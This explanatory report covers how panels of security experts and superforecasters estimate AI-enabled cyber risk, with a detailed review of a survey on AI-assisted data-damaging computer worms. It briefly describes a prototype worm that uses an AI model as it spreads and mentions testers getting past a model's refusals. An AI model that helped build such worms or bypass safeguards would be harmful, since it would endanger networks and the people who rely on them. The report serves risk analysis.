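# Estimating AI and cyber risk with small panels of security experts and superforecasters

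## Why risk models need people's estimates, and how these are collected

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates from people, with some measure of their uncertainty. Engineers, ecologists and intelligence analysts use it when a decision depends on a number that nobody can measure in time. In AI and cyber risk, that number might be the yearly chance that a criminal group breaks into a hospital network with an AI system's help, or the cost of such a break-in. Researchers have put such questions to cybersecurity experts and to superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasting. GovAI, a British research institute, and the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, recently ran a survey on AI-enabled computer worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine). SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk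 management, has run several expert panels.

Part of the demand for these numbers comes from regulation. The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model "systemic" risks with state-of-the-art methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not define those methods. California's SB 53 concerns risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. AI companies' own safety frameworks mostly set limits on what a model can do, so developers need some way to calculate the deaths or financial damage that a model's abilities could lead to.

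### The calculation

A risk model is such a calculation. It splits a harm into parts, called parameters, and combines them into a total. For deliberate attacks, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use four:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 200 criminal groups attack regional hospitals with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each group makes five attempts a year, 3% of attempts succeed, and each successful attack costs the hospital $2 million. The yearly damage is 200 × 5 × 0.03 × $2 million, or $60 million.

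Modellers usually get the 3% by multiplying smaller probabilities. If a group gets into the network in 30% of attempts, stays unnoticed in half of those cases, and locks enough files to force a payment in 20% of the remaining cases, it succeeds in 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 3% of attempts. If the group can get in by either of two routes, its chance of getting in is one minus the chance that both fail. For routes that work 20% and 10% of the time and fail independently, that is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 28%.

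If the $60 million is the total without AI help, it is the baseline. If AI then doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 4.5%, the total becomes $180 million, and the extra $120 million is the uplift.

Errors in the inputs also multiply, so if each of the four could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the total could lie between about $4 million and $960 million. But the four estimates will rarely all be too high or all be too low, so modellers use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for every uncertain parameter, calculates the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and each input has a 90% range of a factor of two in either direction, the total has a 90% range of a factor of four in either direction, here $15 million to $240 million.

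The parameters in a risk model are probably not independent. Jackson and colleagues note that AI abilities tend to rise together, so an AI model that helps with one step of an attack probably helps with the next. They also note that the number of pairwise correlations grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to forty-five with ten. Murray and colleagues concede that their method leaves out an obvious link, since more attackers will presumably try when the chance of success goes up.

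### Where the data run out

Few of these inputs can come straight from records. Failed attacks often leave no public trace, and victims of successful ones have reasons not to disclose them, so an analyst calculating a success rate may not know how many attacks were attempted or how many succeeded. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 specialists, report that damage figures differ so much between sources that even checking a model against past years is difficult.

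The effect of AI is even harder to find in past data. Common databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI was used in an incident, even when other sources confirm that it was. This will get harder, because attackers are making AI part of their routine work and cases without it are becoming scarce. As a result, the baseline risk without AI is as uncertain as the uplift, the risk that AI adds.

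Catastrophic attacks pose a different problem because none has happened yet. Twenty years without one does not rule out a substantial yearly risk. Even if the chance were 14% a year, there would be about a one in twenty chance of going twenty years without an attack. The record from those years also could not include the effects of AI abilities that did not yet exist.

Tests of AI systems provide some of the missing evidence. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which developers score their models, can show that a model has an ability, but not how often criminals would use it or how much damage would follow. Uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without an AI system, come closer to measuring these. Murray and colleagues object that such studies are expensive and tied to particular models, which newer ones soon replace.

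Researchers therefore ask people for estimates, though not everyone is comfortable with how readily they do so. Kotra, Lee and colleagues (1996) wrote *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* as guidance for the American nuclear waste programme. They treat elicitation as something to use once other ways of getting the information have proved impractical, and they worried that the Department of Energy would use it to avoid collecting data. The same worry applies to cyber risk, and experts struggle to give informed answers without any data. But they can combine fragments, such as a few incident reports, some test results and experience of how defenders behave, into one estimate with a range around it.

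### From a judgment to a number

Panelists usually give a best guess with a low and a high value. The range matters as much as the guess, and people are bad at setting it. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the truth. Half of the 40 questions were about the IT industry and half about the university, so each group was expert on one subject and novice on the other. Only about 40% of the ranges contained the true value. On questions whose answers were percentages, experts' ranges contained it 44% of the time and novices' 41%. The difference was small because the experts' ranges were closer to the truth but also narrower, and these two effects nearly cancelled out.

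A change in the wording of the question helps somewhat. In the older three-point form, the researcher fixes the confidence level and asks for, say, an 80% range. The four-point form asks, in this order, for:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. the best guess
4. the respondent's confidence, in per cent, that the truth lies between the first two

Asking for the extremes first keeps people from settling on a favourite number and then adding a little on each side. Because respondents choose their own confidence levels, the analyst has to stretch or shrink the ranges to a common level before comparing them. If *B* is the best guess, *L* the lowest value, *C* the stated confidence and *S* the common level, the new lower bound is *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*. The upper bound is calculated the same way from the highest value. Someone who gives a lowest value of 6, a highest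 value of 20 and a best guess of 10, with 60% confidence, has an 80% range of about 4.7 to 23.3.

Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested this four-point form in 2010 on epidemiologists, public health specialists and ecologists, in three studies of 21 to 34 people. The experts' 80% ranges contained the true value 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but much less so than in earlier research. The direct comparison with the three-point form favoured the four-point form, but it used only two small studies, and its margin of error ran from almost no benefit to a very large one.

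A panel's answers then need combining. Suppose five experts put the success rate in the hospital example at 2%, 3%, 5%, 8% and 40%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, and the mean is 11.6%. Yearly damage comes to $100 million with the median and $232 million with the mean. The median protects the result from one extreme answer, but if the fifth expert knows something the others do not, using the median loses most of that knowledge. Anyone who trusts all five experts equally should arrive at 11.6%. The interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers, runs from 3% to 8%. It measures how much the experts disagree, and it can be narrow even when each of them is very unsure.

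Nuclear regulators faced this problem in the 1980s. Two American teams estimated earthquake hazards at reactor sites east of the Rocky Mountains. Both relied on experts to interpret essentially the same data, but their results differed significantly. According to Kotra and colleagues, a later review attributed the difference, in general, to how the teams had combined the experts' answers.

### Delphi and the IDEA protocol

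Most structured methods for collecting expert estimates descend from the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND, an American think tank, developed in the 1950s. Each expert reads the same briefing, answers alone and gives written reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and the arguments, especially those behind outlying estimates. The experts then revise their answers, and the cycle repeats until the answers settle or the planned rounds run out. Anonymity is meant to stop the most senior person from deciding the result. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), a three-round study usually takes three to four months, and the specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

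The IDEA protocol, which SaferAI uses, is a shorter variant. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, set out its four steps:

- **Investigate.** Experts clarify the questions, look for evidence and give a first estimate privately.
- **Discuss.** They see how their answers compare with everyone else's, under code names, and a facilitator has them explain the differences.
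- **Estimate.** Each gives a second, private estimate.
- **Aggregate.** The analyst combines the second estimates, usually by taking the mean of the low values, of the best guesses and of the high values.

The experts discuss their estimates to bring out evidence and to find out whether they have read a question differently, but they don't have to agree. In one of the guide's examples, a panel estimated the number of crown-of-thorns starfish on a part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, every expert but one gave a best guess of 0.5 or less, and the remaining guess was high enough to bring the panel's mean to 10.16. After discussion, three people, including the outlier, changed their answers, and the mean fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. One example proves little about the method in general, but it shows how much one person can change a small panel's mean.

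SaferAI's version differs from the guide in places. Hemming and colleagues recommend withholding background material until after the first round, because people stick close to any figure they have seen. Murray and colleagues provide base rates and incident reports at the start, which makes the first answers better informed but less independent of one another. The guide also drops the fourth question, on confidence, when experts are estimating the probability of a single event, since few people can say how sure they are of a probability. SaferAI asks it for probabilities too, which is easier to defend if the expert thinks of the probability as a share of many attempts.

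Making these estimates is a lot of work for experts. Hemming and colleagues advise asking no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. A cyber risk model with 20 parameters, each estimated for five levels of AI ability, requires 100 answers of four numbers each, followed by a second round. Murray and colleagues skip the parameters that AI is unlikely to change much, but a single model can still take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

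The best-known precedent is a larger study, NUREG-1150, published in final form in 1990. In it, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assessed the risk of severe accidents at five nuclear power plants, using expert panels to supply probability distributions for key parameters. The report lists six panels of 6 to 11 members, 52 people in all, supported by a far larger staff of analysts, though Lorenz and Fritz speak of several hundred experts. The work took years. A first draft in 1987 drew about 800 pages of public comments, and the NRC changed the analysis so much that it later told readers to stop using that draft. Few groups that study AI risk could pay for anything similar, and the AI systems in question would be obsolete before the panels had finished.

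### Superforecasters

The other group of respondents, superforecasters, comes from forecasting tournaments run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Research teams competed to predict world events, such as whether a government would fall by a given date. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and gave roughly the best 2% the title of superforecaster after each season. The IDEA protocol had its first full test in the same programme.

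The tournaments ranked people by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect to score 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%. The tournaments used an older version of the score that adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles all these figures.

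Hemming and colleagues report that past performance on closely related questions is the best guide to who will estimate well, and that experience, publications and the respect of colleagues are poor guides. This finding supports selecting experts by score, and it also underlies performance weighting, which gives more weight to experts who did well on questions with known answers. But superforecasters earned their label mostly on political and economic questions that had an answer within months. Jackson and colleagues consider it an open question whether this skill carries over to questions such as how a given AI ability affects one step of a cyberattack.

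Cybersecurity experts know how attacks work, but few of them also follow AI closely, and many have never given a probability and had it scored. Superforecasters have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Murray and colleagues have the experts give the estimates and the superforecasters question their reasons in the discussion. The worm survey included both groups, so their answers can be compared to see how much a risk estimate depends on which group gives it.

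## The computer-worm survey: its model, questions and respondents

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimated how much more damage computer worms would do if AI made the hardest part of building them much easier. They wrote the report at GovAI and ran its survey with the Forecasting Research Institute between July 2025 and January 2026. Cybersecurity experts and superforecasters estimated the parameters of a small risk model and also estimated the total risk directly.

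### The worms in question

A data-damaging worm wipes, encrypts or corrupts data on many machines. The best-known examples are WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017. North Korea apparently released WannaCry to collect ransoms. Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, but the worm also hit companies in other countries. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, though the records behind both figures are poor.

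Both worms relied on exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of software flaws. The US National Security Agency had developed these exploits, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published them in April 2017. Halstead and Righetti call exploits this powerful "elite". An elite exploit needs no action by the victim, lets the attacker run code remotely with at least administrator rights, and works on more than 10 million systems.

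They argue that elite exploits are the main bottleneck to building such a worm. In a dataset of major worm attacks from 1998 to 2023, the only ones since 2009 are WannaCry and NotPetya, and both came soon after the leak. Finding people willing to release a worm seems less of an obstacle. Before 2005, when security was weaker, lone hackers often released worms, one of which, ILOVEYOU, reached about 50 million systems.

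The same episode is also some evidence against the argument, because anyone could use the exploits after the leak, yet no lone hacker built a worm as destructive as WannaCry before most machines had the patch. Even North Korea's hackers made numerous errors in WannaCry's code. Writing the parts of a worm other than the exploits is therefore not trivial, and the researchers asked about it separately.

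The model leaves out worms that only clog networks, worms that recruit machines for later attacks, sabotage of physical equipment, and spying. It covers economic losses but not political or human ones. It also leaves out worms that use AI to change their own code after release, which may prove to be the most important omission. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a prototype that uses the computing power of the machines it infects for AI reasoning as it spreads. They built it in an isolated virtual environment with a freely available AI model. Such worms do not depend on a single weakness, according to Scientific American, so one might do great damage without any elite exploit.

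### Five classes of attacker

Halstead and Righetti sort attackers by the largest operation they could mount, using definitions from a 2024 RAND report. TA stands for threat actor.

| Class | Examples | Largest operation | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person, several days, $1,000 | About 1 million |
| TA2 | Individual professional hackers | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
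| TA3 | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorist organisations | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | 100–1,000 |
| TA4 | North Korea, Iran | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million | 10–50 |
| TA5 | United States, China, Russia | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | About 5 |

The numbers in the last column come from the survey's respondents, so they are rough. A state counts as one actor however many hacking teams it has. For simplicity, the authors also assume that all actors in a class are equally capable, for example that Iran is as capable as North Korea and that individual professional hackers are all equally capable.

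### Elite Exploit Uplift

Respondents considered two scenarios. In the baseline, AI improves no further. In the other, which Halstead and Righetti call Elite Exploit Uplift, an experimental study "conducted at the end of 2025" finds that "25% of TA2 actors" with access to frontier (the most advanced) AI models are able "to find vulnerabilities and write elite exploits", "assuming three months of full-time effort". In their summary, they describe TA2 actors as "moderately skilled single hackers".

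This wording is useful because an AI company could in principle run the study and look up the risk estimate for its result. But respondents had to imagine for themselves what else would be true if the condition were met. An AI model that writes elite exploits would have other abilities too, and the authors think it would probably also help with the rest of the worm, since both tasks depend on coding skill. Two respondents could therefore accept the same condition but imagine quite different AI systems.

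Unless a question stated otherwise, respondents were to assume that the AI models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and modify them, and had no safeguards. The instructions explained how users can strip safeguards from such models, but also noted that open models may help defenders find and patch flaws. In the risk model, however, the authors assume that defenders gain nothing from AI. This difference alone could make the direct estimates differ from the model's results.

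In the first wave, respondents also judged two other ways of releasing the models. Under one, companies keep the models on their own servers and train them to refuse requests for exploits. Five testers working for a week cannot find a general way around these safeguards, but ten testers working for two months can. Under the other, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of vetted bug hunters get unrestricted access four months before everyone else. This detail makes respondents less likely to picture different policies, but it also gives them a lot to keep in mind while estimating a small probability.

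The uplift scenario has become less remote since the survey. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which was far better at writing exploits than its predecessors. One of its exploits gave full control of machines running the FreeBSD operating system without any action by the victim, but too few machines run FreeBSD for the exploit to count as elite. Halstead and Righetti did not think the scenario's condition had been met, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public, but they could not rule out that an open-weight model of the same ability would meet it.

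### From capability to damage

For each class the model has two probabilities. Capability is the chance that a randomly chosen actor in the class could launch a data-damaging worm within the next year if it wanted to. Willingness is the chance that at least one actor in the class would launch one within the year if it could. Multiplying them gives *p*, the chance that the class carries out an attack:

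*p*ᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

The classes combine like the two routes into the hospital network: the chance of at least one attack is one minus the chance that no class attacks. The sign ∏ means that the terms for all five classes are multiplied together:

P(at least one attack) = 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ)

Expected damage is this probability times the damage from one attack. The marginal damage is the uplift scenario's expected damage minus the baseline's.

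The following numbers are invented to show the calculation.

| Class | Willingness | Capability, baseline | Capability, uplift | *p*, baseline | *p*, uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TA2 | 90% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 18% |
| TA3 | 50% | 2% | 20% | 1% | 10% |
| TA4 | 10% | 30% | 50% | 3% | 5% |
| TA5 | 5% | 90% | 90% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

The chance of at least one attack is 8.3% in the baseline and 33% with uplift. If an attack costs $20 billion, expected damage rises from about $1.7 billion to $6.6 billion a year, so the marginal damage is about $5 billion. Adding the uplift probabilities would give 37.5%, because that double-counts years in which two classes attack.

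The formula is exact only if the classes are independent, and they probably are not. If defences are weaker than expected, criminal groups and states will both find attacks easier. Attacks by different classes would then fall in the same years more often, and the chance of at least one attack would be somewhat lower than the formula gives.

Unlike the four-part formula of Murray and colleagues, this model leaves out the number of attackers and the number of attempts. Halstead and Righetti wanted few parameters. They cite evidence that simple models forecast at least as well as complex ones when data are sparse, and point out that every added parameter gives researchers another choice that readers can hardly check.

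They count only the first attack because it would change the odds of later ones. It might alarm companies and governments into improving their security, or it might inspire copycats, and they saw no good way to model either effect. They add that AI companies' safety policies are mainly meant to prevent sudden disasters that strike before society can respond. Counting only the first attack caps the result, so in the example above, expected damage can never exceed $20 billion, however many hackers gain the ability. If thousands of them gained it at once, several worms might appear within weeks, before anyone could respond to the first, and the model would still count only one.

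### Where the multiplication goes wrong

To assess capability, the researchers asked respondents for the chance that an actor can develop an elite exploit, and the chance that it can do the remaining work if someone else has already published the exploit. They multiply the two to get the chance that the actor can do everything. Suppose a criminal group has a 6% chance of developing the exploit and a 33% chance of building the rest of the worm with a published one. The product is about 2%. But the researchers think developing the exploit is much harder than the remaining work, so a group that can do the first can probably do both. In that case the true figure is close to 6%, three times the product.

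Halstead and Righetti acknowledge a different problem with willingness. It is the chance that *at least one* actor in a class is willing, so it depends on how many actors the class contains. If each hacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being willing in a given year, the chance that at least one is willing is 63% in a class of 10,000 and more than 99.9% in a class of 100,000. In retrospect, they think a separate parameter for the number of actors might have been better.

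The size of the class matters for capability too. Multiplying capability by willingness makes sense if either all TA2 hackers have the ability or none do, and 25% is the chance that they all do. But in Elite Exploit Uplift, a quarter of the hackers can write an elite exploit, which is 25,000 people in a class of 100,000. If each has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being willing, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them attacks, leaving aside the rest of the worm. Multiplying 25% by the chance that anyone in the whole class is willing gives only 25%. In a class of 10,000 the gap is much smaller, 22% against 16%. Unless respondents allowed for this in their answers, the model may considerably understate how much AI would add to the risk from lone hackers.

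### Who set the damages

Halstead and Righetti themselves estimated the damage from an attack for the risk model, rather than asking respondents, because they thought it depended more on economics than on knowledge of cybersecurity. They drew on the losses from WannaCry and NotPetya, and on scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's in which a worm costs the world economy between $85 billion and $193 billion.

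Their reason is only partly convincing, because the damage also depends on how far a worm gets before firewalls, monitoring software and patches stop it. They themselves write that judging this requires knowledge of the most advanced methods of attack, which makes it a question for security experts.

The authors' damage range is also inconsistent. They derive damages of $10 billion to $150 billion, but say that the calculation used $1 billion to $150 billion. If this is a 90% range and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a lower end of $10 billion gives a median of about $39 billion, while $1 billion gives about $12 billion. Because the experts' and the superforecasters' totals both use the authors' damage figure, the model's results cannot reflect any disagreement between the two groups about damage.

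### The two waves

Before the main survey, the researchers twice tested draft questions on a few experts and superforecasters, each time rewording the questions based on how people had understood them. They then invited 33 people by email and paid participants an average of about $700 for their time. Respondents received a 16-page briefing, a shortened early version of the report that left out the researchers' own probabilities and the reasons for them.

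The first wave ran in July and August 2025, and 13 superforecasters and 8 experts responded. Six of the experts completed the full survey and two completed shorter versions. Respondents estimated capability and willingness over three months. They also directly estimated the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026, and the total damage from all data-damaging worms that year.

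The second wave ran in December 2025 and January 2026. Again 13 superforecasters responded, but only 4 experts did. The researchers asked only about capability and willingness, this time over twelve months to match the model, which estimates yearly risk. They also wanted to let respondents revise their estimates after Anthropic reported on the misuse of its models for cyberattacks.

These changes make the two waves hard to compare. A higher answer in December could reflect the longer period, Anthropic's report or the smaller number of experts. The earlier three-month answers also can't be reliably converted to one-year answers. A 5% chance in three months becomes 18.5% in a year if the quarters are independent, but a hacker who lacks the skill to write an exploit in the first quarter may well lack it in the other three.

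The published parameter estimates come from the second wave and the direct estimates from the first. Comparing the model's total with the direct estimates therefore also compares the views of four experts in winter with those of up to eight the previous summer. Halstead and Righetti call the worm survey a pilot and warn that a single answer can change its results. A related survey on biological risk, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, had 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters.

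### Recruitment, scoring and discussion

The experts were a convenience sample, chosen because the researchers could easily reach them and they had time. Some had also commented on drafts of the report, so they already knew its argument that elite exploits are the bottleneck and may have helped to shape it. Their agreement with it is therefore weaker evidence than agreement from outsiders would be. Halstead and Righetti see no such problem with the superforecasters. Agreement between the authors and the respondents also calls for some caution, because the authors moved several of their own capability estimates towards the survey's answers where other evidence was thin.

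Nobody will be able to score most of the answers. The uplift questions depend on the result of an imaginary study. By the second wave, the date of that study had arrived, so respondents had to imagine a different present. The baseline questions assume that AI would not improve any further, but it has improved a great deal. Even a $10 billion worm attack in 2026 would not show whose estimates were right, because it would have happened in neither scenario. The superforecasters therefore worked without the scores and feedback they had in the tournaments.

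Respondents also had no chance to discuss their answers and revise them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) used a Delphi study with human experts, and Halstead and Righetti suggest something similar for a future version of their survey. Discussion would have been especially useful because some definitions are easy to misread. Someone who took willingness to mean the chance that a typical hobbyist would release a worm, rather than the chance that at least one in a million would, might answer 0.01% instead of 99%. Without discussion, it is hard to tell such a misreading from a real disagreement.

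Halstead and Righetti left their own estimates and reasoning out of the briefing so that respondents would not anchor on their numbers. This gave respondents less information and made it harder to find out why any of them disagreed with the authors. A respondent might have known something the authors had missed, or might never have seen the evidence that persuaded them. Halstead and Righetti now think it would be better to share the full report, including their estimates. Sharing it from the start would bring back the anchoring problem, but with two waves they could have collected independent answers in the first and sent out the report before the second.

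## Asking for the parameters or for the total risk

The worm survey's respondents also estimated the total risk directly, without deriving it from capability and willingness. These estimates can be used to check the risk model, and some researchers would trust them more than the model.

### Arguments for each method

Splitting a risk into parameters allows narrower questions, which experts on SaferAI's panels found easier to think about. Narrow questions also make it more likely that everyone pictures the same attack. One expert asked about total damage from ransomware may think of hospitals and another of small firms, and their answers may differ tenfold even if they agree on every fact.

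The parameters also show where the total comes from. If one expert expects $1 billion in damage and another $10 billion, comparing their parameters might show that they disagree only about how willing North Korea is to release a worm, and they can then focus their discussion on that. Halstead and Righetti add that a risk model can show which parameter is worth an experiment. SaferAI wants to trace risk to its causes so that defenders know which step of an attack to make harder.

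But an expert who estimates the total risk can consider anything relevant, including what the modeller left out. For example, profitable attacks would attract more criminals, but they would also lead companies to spend more on security, and governments might intervene. A model with a fixed number of attackers and a fixed chance of success misses these effects. Modellers could add them, but each one requires more parameters that someone has to estimate.

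Errors can also build up when the parameters are wrong in the same direction. If ten factors are each 20% too high, their product is more than six times the true value.

Experts tend to agree more on narrow questions, which makes their answers easier to combine. But if they agree on every parameter and still disagree about the total, at least some of them must think the model is wrong, and a total calculated from their parameters won't show this disagreement. When experts estimate the total directly, each does the modelling privately and nobody can check it. Researchers with enough time and money can ask for both and look into any gap between the two totals.

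### What experiments have found

Most experiments on splitting have used general-knowledge questions, whose answers the researchers could look up. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, had 280 people estimate quantities either directly or in parts. Splitting helped with five of the six quantities in the millions or billions. Direct estimates of the yearly number of car accidents in the United States were typically wrong by a factor of 93, compared with less than two for split estimates.

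For small quantities, splitting the estimate into parts made it worse in three of four cases. For the number of Argentines who move to the United States each year, the typical error grew from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47. People were as unsure about each part as about the total, so splitting only gave them more chances to be wrong.

MacGregor and Armstrong think that splitting helps with very large numbers because people have little feel for them. As an example, they cite a misprint in an earlier paper by Armstrong that turned 66.5 million cards sent to a Philadelphia radio station into 66.5 billion. Other papers repeated the figure without question.

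Yearly damage in dollars is hard to grasp, so it probably makes sense to estimate the chance of an attack and its cost separately. There is less reason to split the chance itself into parts. A probability of 10% is not hard to grasp, and respondents may know no more about Iran's willingness to release a worm than about the chance that anyone releases one.

SaferAI's researchers rely on different evidence. They cite *Uncertain Judgements*, by O'Hagan, Buck and colleagues, a textbook on elicitation, which points to several studies in favour of splitting. In one of these, *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, either directly or by way of a related event. Applied to worms, the second method might use the chance that someone leaks elite exploits (say 10%), the chance of a major worm if that happens (60%),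 and the chance if it does not (5%):

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 5% = 10.5%

Answers reached this way were more accurate, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. The study attributes this to smaller random errors and less extreme probabilities. Both make sense for a weighted average, which lies between the two probabilities it combines, here 5% and 60%. But cyber risk models mostly multiply probabilities along a chain of steps, and the product can be much closer to zero than any of them, so the result gives little support for the models SaferAI builds.

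Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, asked subjects for probability distributions for almanac quantities, either directly or by splitting each quantity into parts. Splitting did not significantly change the accuracy of the middle estimates or the calibration of the distributions, whether the researchers or the subjects chose the parts. Direct estimates tended to be too low, though, and split estimates too high.

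The usual worry about chains of probabilities is that the result will be too low. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a review on an internet forum, cites two writers who argue this, but finds hardly any experiments that test decomposition on yes-or-no events. Such a bias is plausible because people may overlook some routes to the event, and may forget that an attacker who has managed the first step is more likely to manage the second. The worm model's capability estimates have the latter problem.

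Halstead and Righetti cite a newer experiment in support of splitting, *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, by Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024). It hardly bears on their model, because participants did not break a quantity into factors and multiply them. The 285 participants estimated facts about animals, such as how long a red fox lives. After a first guess, some of them thought of two similar animals, estimated the same fact for those, and then revised their guess, which improved their estimates.

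The most encouraging recent result comes from Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*. Small groups discussed estimation questions in online chatrooms. A group estimating the height of the Eiffel Tower, for example, might reason that it is like a building of 100 storeys, each 3.5 metres high. In an experiment with 240 people, groups told to split up the problem did better than groups told to combine their first guesses. In a further experiment, splitting up the problem helped more when people did it together than when they did it alone. Respondents to the worm survey worked alone and had to use the researchers' parameters. SaferAI's panels discuss their estimates, but they also use parameters that someone else has chosen.

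None of these experiments asked specialists about rare attacks. Part of the benefit may also come from extra effort, since people who split up a problem usually spend longer on it.

### The chance of a $10 billion worm

Under Elite Exploit Uplift, the median expert put the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 at 41%, or 3.5 times the baseline. The median superforecaster put it at 15%, or 3 times the baseline. The baseline answers were therefore about 12% and 5%. By Halstead and Righetti's estimates, only one worm since 2009, NotPetya, has done that much damage, a rate of about 6% a year.

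Halstead and Righetti then turned the baseline answers into yearly damage from the first major attack, assuming such an attack costs between $10 billion and $100 billion. They got $2.4 billion for the experts and $0.99 billion for the superforecasters, with 90% ranges of $0.47–12 billion and $0.11–7.8 billion. Dividing these medians by 12% and 5% gives about $20 billion per attack for both groups. The historical rate is on the order of $1 billion a year, based on about $11 billion in combined damage from WannaCry and NotPetya over some 16 years.

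Respondents' reasons for expecting more attacks under Elite Exploit Uplift partly match the model. They noted that individual professional hackers are numerous and less restrained than the most capable states. But they thought less skilled attackers were more likely to cause massive damage by accident, because they target their attacks poorly. The model cannot represent this because it uses the same damage figure for every class of attacker. Several respondents expected a dangerous period just after a new AI ability appears, before defenders catch up, which the model also omits.

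These answers are not a fully independent check, because the respondents had read Halstead and Righetti's briefing and estimated the model's parameters in the same survey. People who had never seen the model might have given quite different totals.

### How a 0.1% chance can dominate the total

The other direct question was about total damage from all data-damaging worms in 2026. Respondents gave a probability for each of several ranges, or bins, with each bin ten times as high as the one before. In the baseline, the median superforecaster gave a 35% chance of damage between $100 million and $1 billion, and a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. The median expert gave 20% and 0.095%.

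To get expected damage, the researchers multiplied each bin's probability by its damage and added the results. The table below shows an example, using each bin's midpoint as its damage. The 35% and the 0.1% are the superforecasters' medians. The other probabilities are invented, but they give a 5% chance of at least $10 billion in damage.

| Damage in the year | Probability | Midpoint | Probability × midpoint |
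|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 47% | $50 million | $0.02 billion |
| $100 million–$1 billion | 35% | $550 million | $0.19 billion |
| $1–10 billion | 13% | $5.5 billion | $0.72 billion |
| $10–100 billion | 4.3% | $55 billion | $2.4 billion |
| $100 billion–$1 trillion | 0.6% | $550 billion | $3.3 billion |
| $1–10 trillion | 0.1% | $5.5 trillion | $5.5 billion |

The expected damage totals about $12 billion. The last two rows account for 0.7% of the probability but almost three-quarters of the expected damage. The 0.1% chance in the last row adds about 29 times as much to the total as the 35% chance in the second row.

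Small changes in the highest bins therefore have a large effect on the total. If the respondent had said 0.01% instead of 0.1% for the last bin, the total would be about $7 billion. Few people can tell two such small probabilities apart. The total would also be about $7 billion if each bin were represented by a lower value, such as its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which is $3.2 trillion for the last bin.

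The choice of bins can also influence the answers. Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, showed that people's probabilities are biased towards an even spread over the categories they are offered. If the respondent's answers moved 1% of the way towards an even spread over the table's six bins, the total would rise from $12 billion to $22 billion.

In the survey, respondents saw their calculated totals and could change them. The final medians in the baseline were $15 billion for experts and $10 billion for superforecasters. This is some evidence that respondents meant what their probabilities implied, though people are often reluctant to overrule a figure a researcher has calculated for them.

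Halstead and Righetti find these baselines implausible because they are about ten times the historical rate. They doubt that worms causing less than $1 billion each account for the difference, because worms spread exponentially, so the largest attacks should cause most of the damage. They put more weight on their other estimates.

Their argument explains why small worms cannot close the gap, but it does not show that the respondents were wrong. If rare, enormous attacks account for most of the expected damage, the historical rate will usually be too low. Sixteen years without such an attack is almost no evidence against a yearly chance of 0.1%.

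A better reason for doubt is that a trillion-dollar worm may not be possible. Halstead and Righetti calculated that WannaCry would have caused $3.9 trillion in damage if it had kept spreading at the same speed for another 13 hours and no machine had been patched. They do not believe this figure, because the worm would have slowed down as it ran out of new machines, and defenders would have had time to disconnect theirs. A company that has shut down because a tenth of its computers are infected also loses much less when the rest are infected. They therefore think even a worst-case attack would probably not cost much more than $100 billion.

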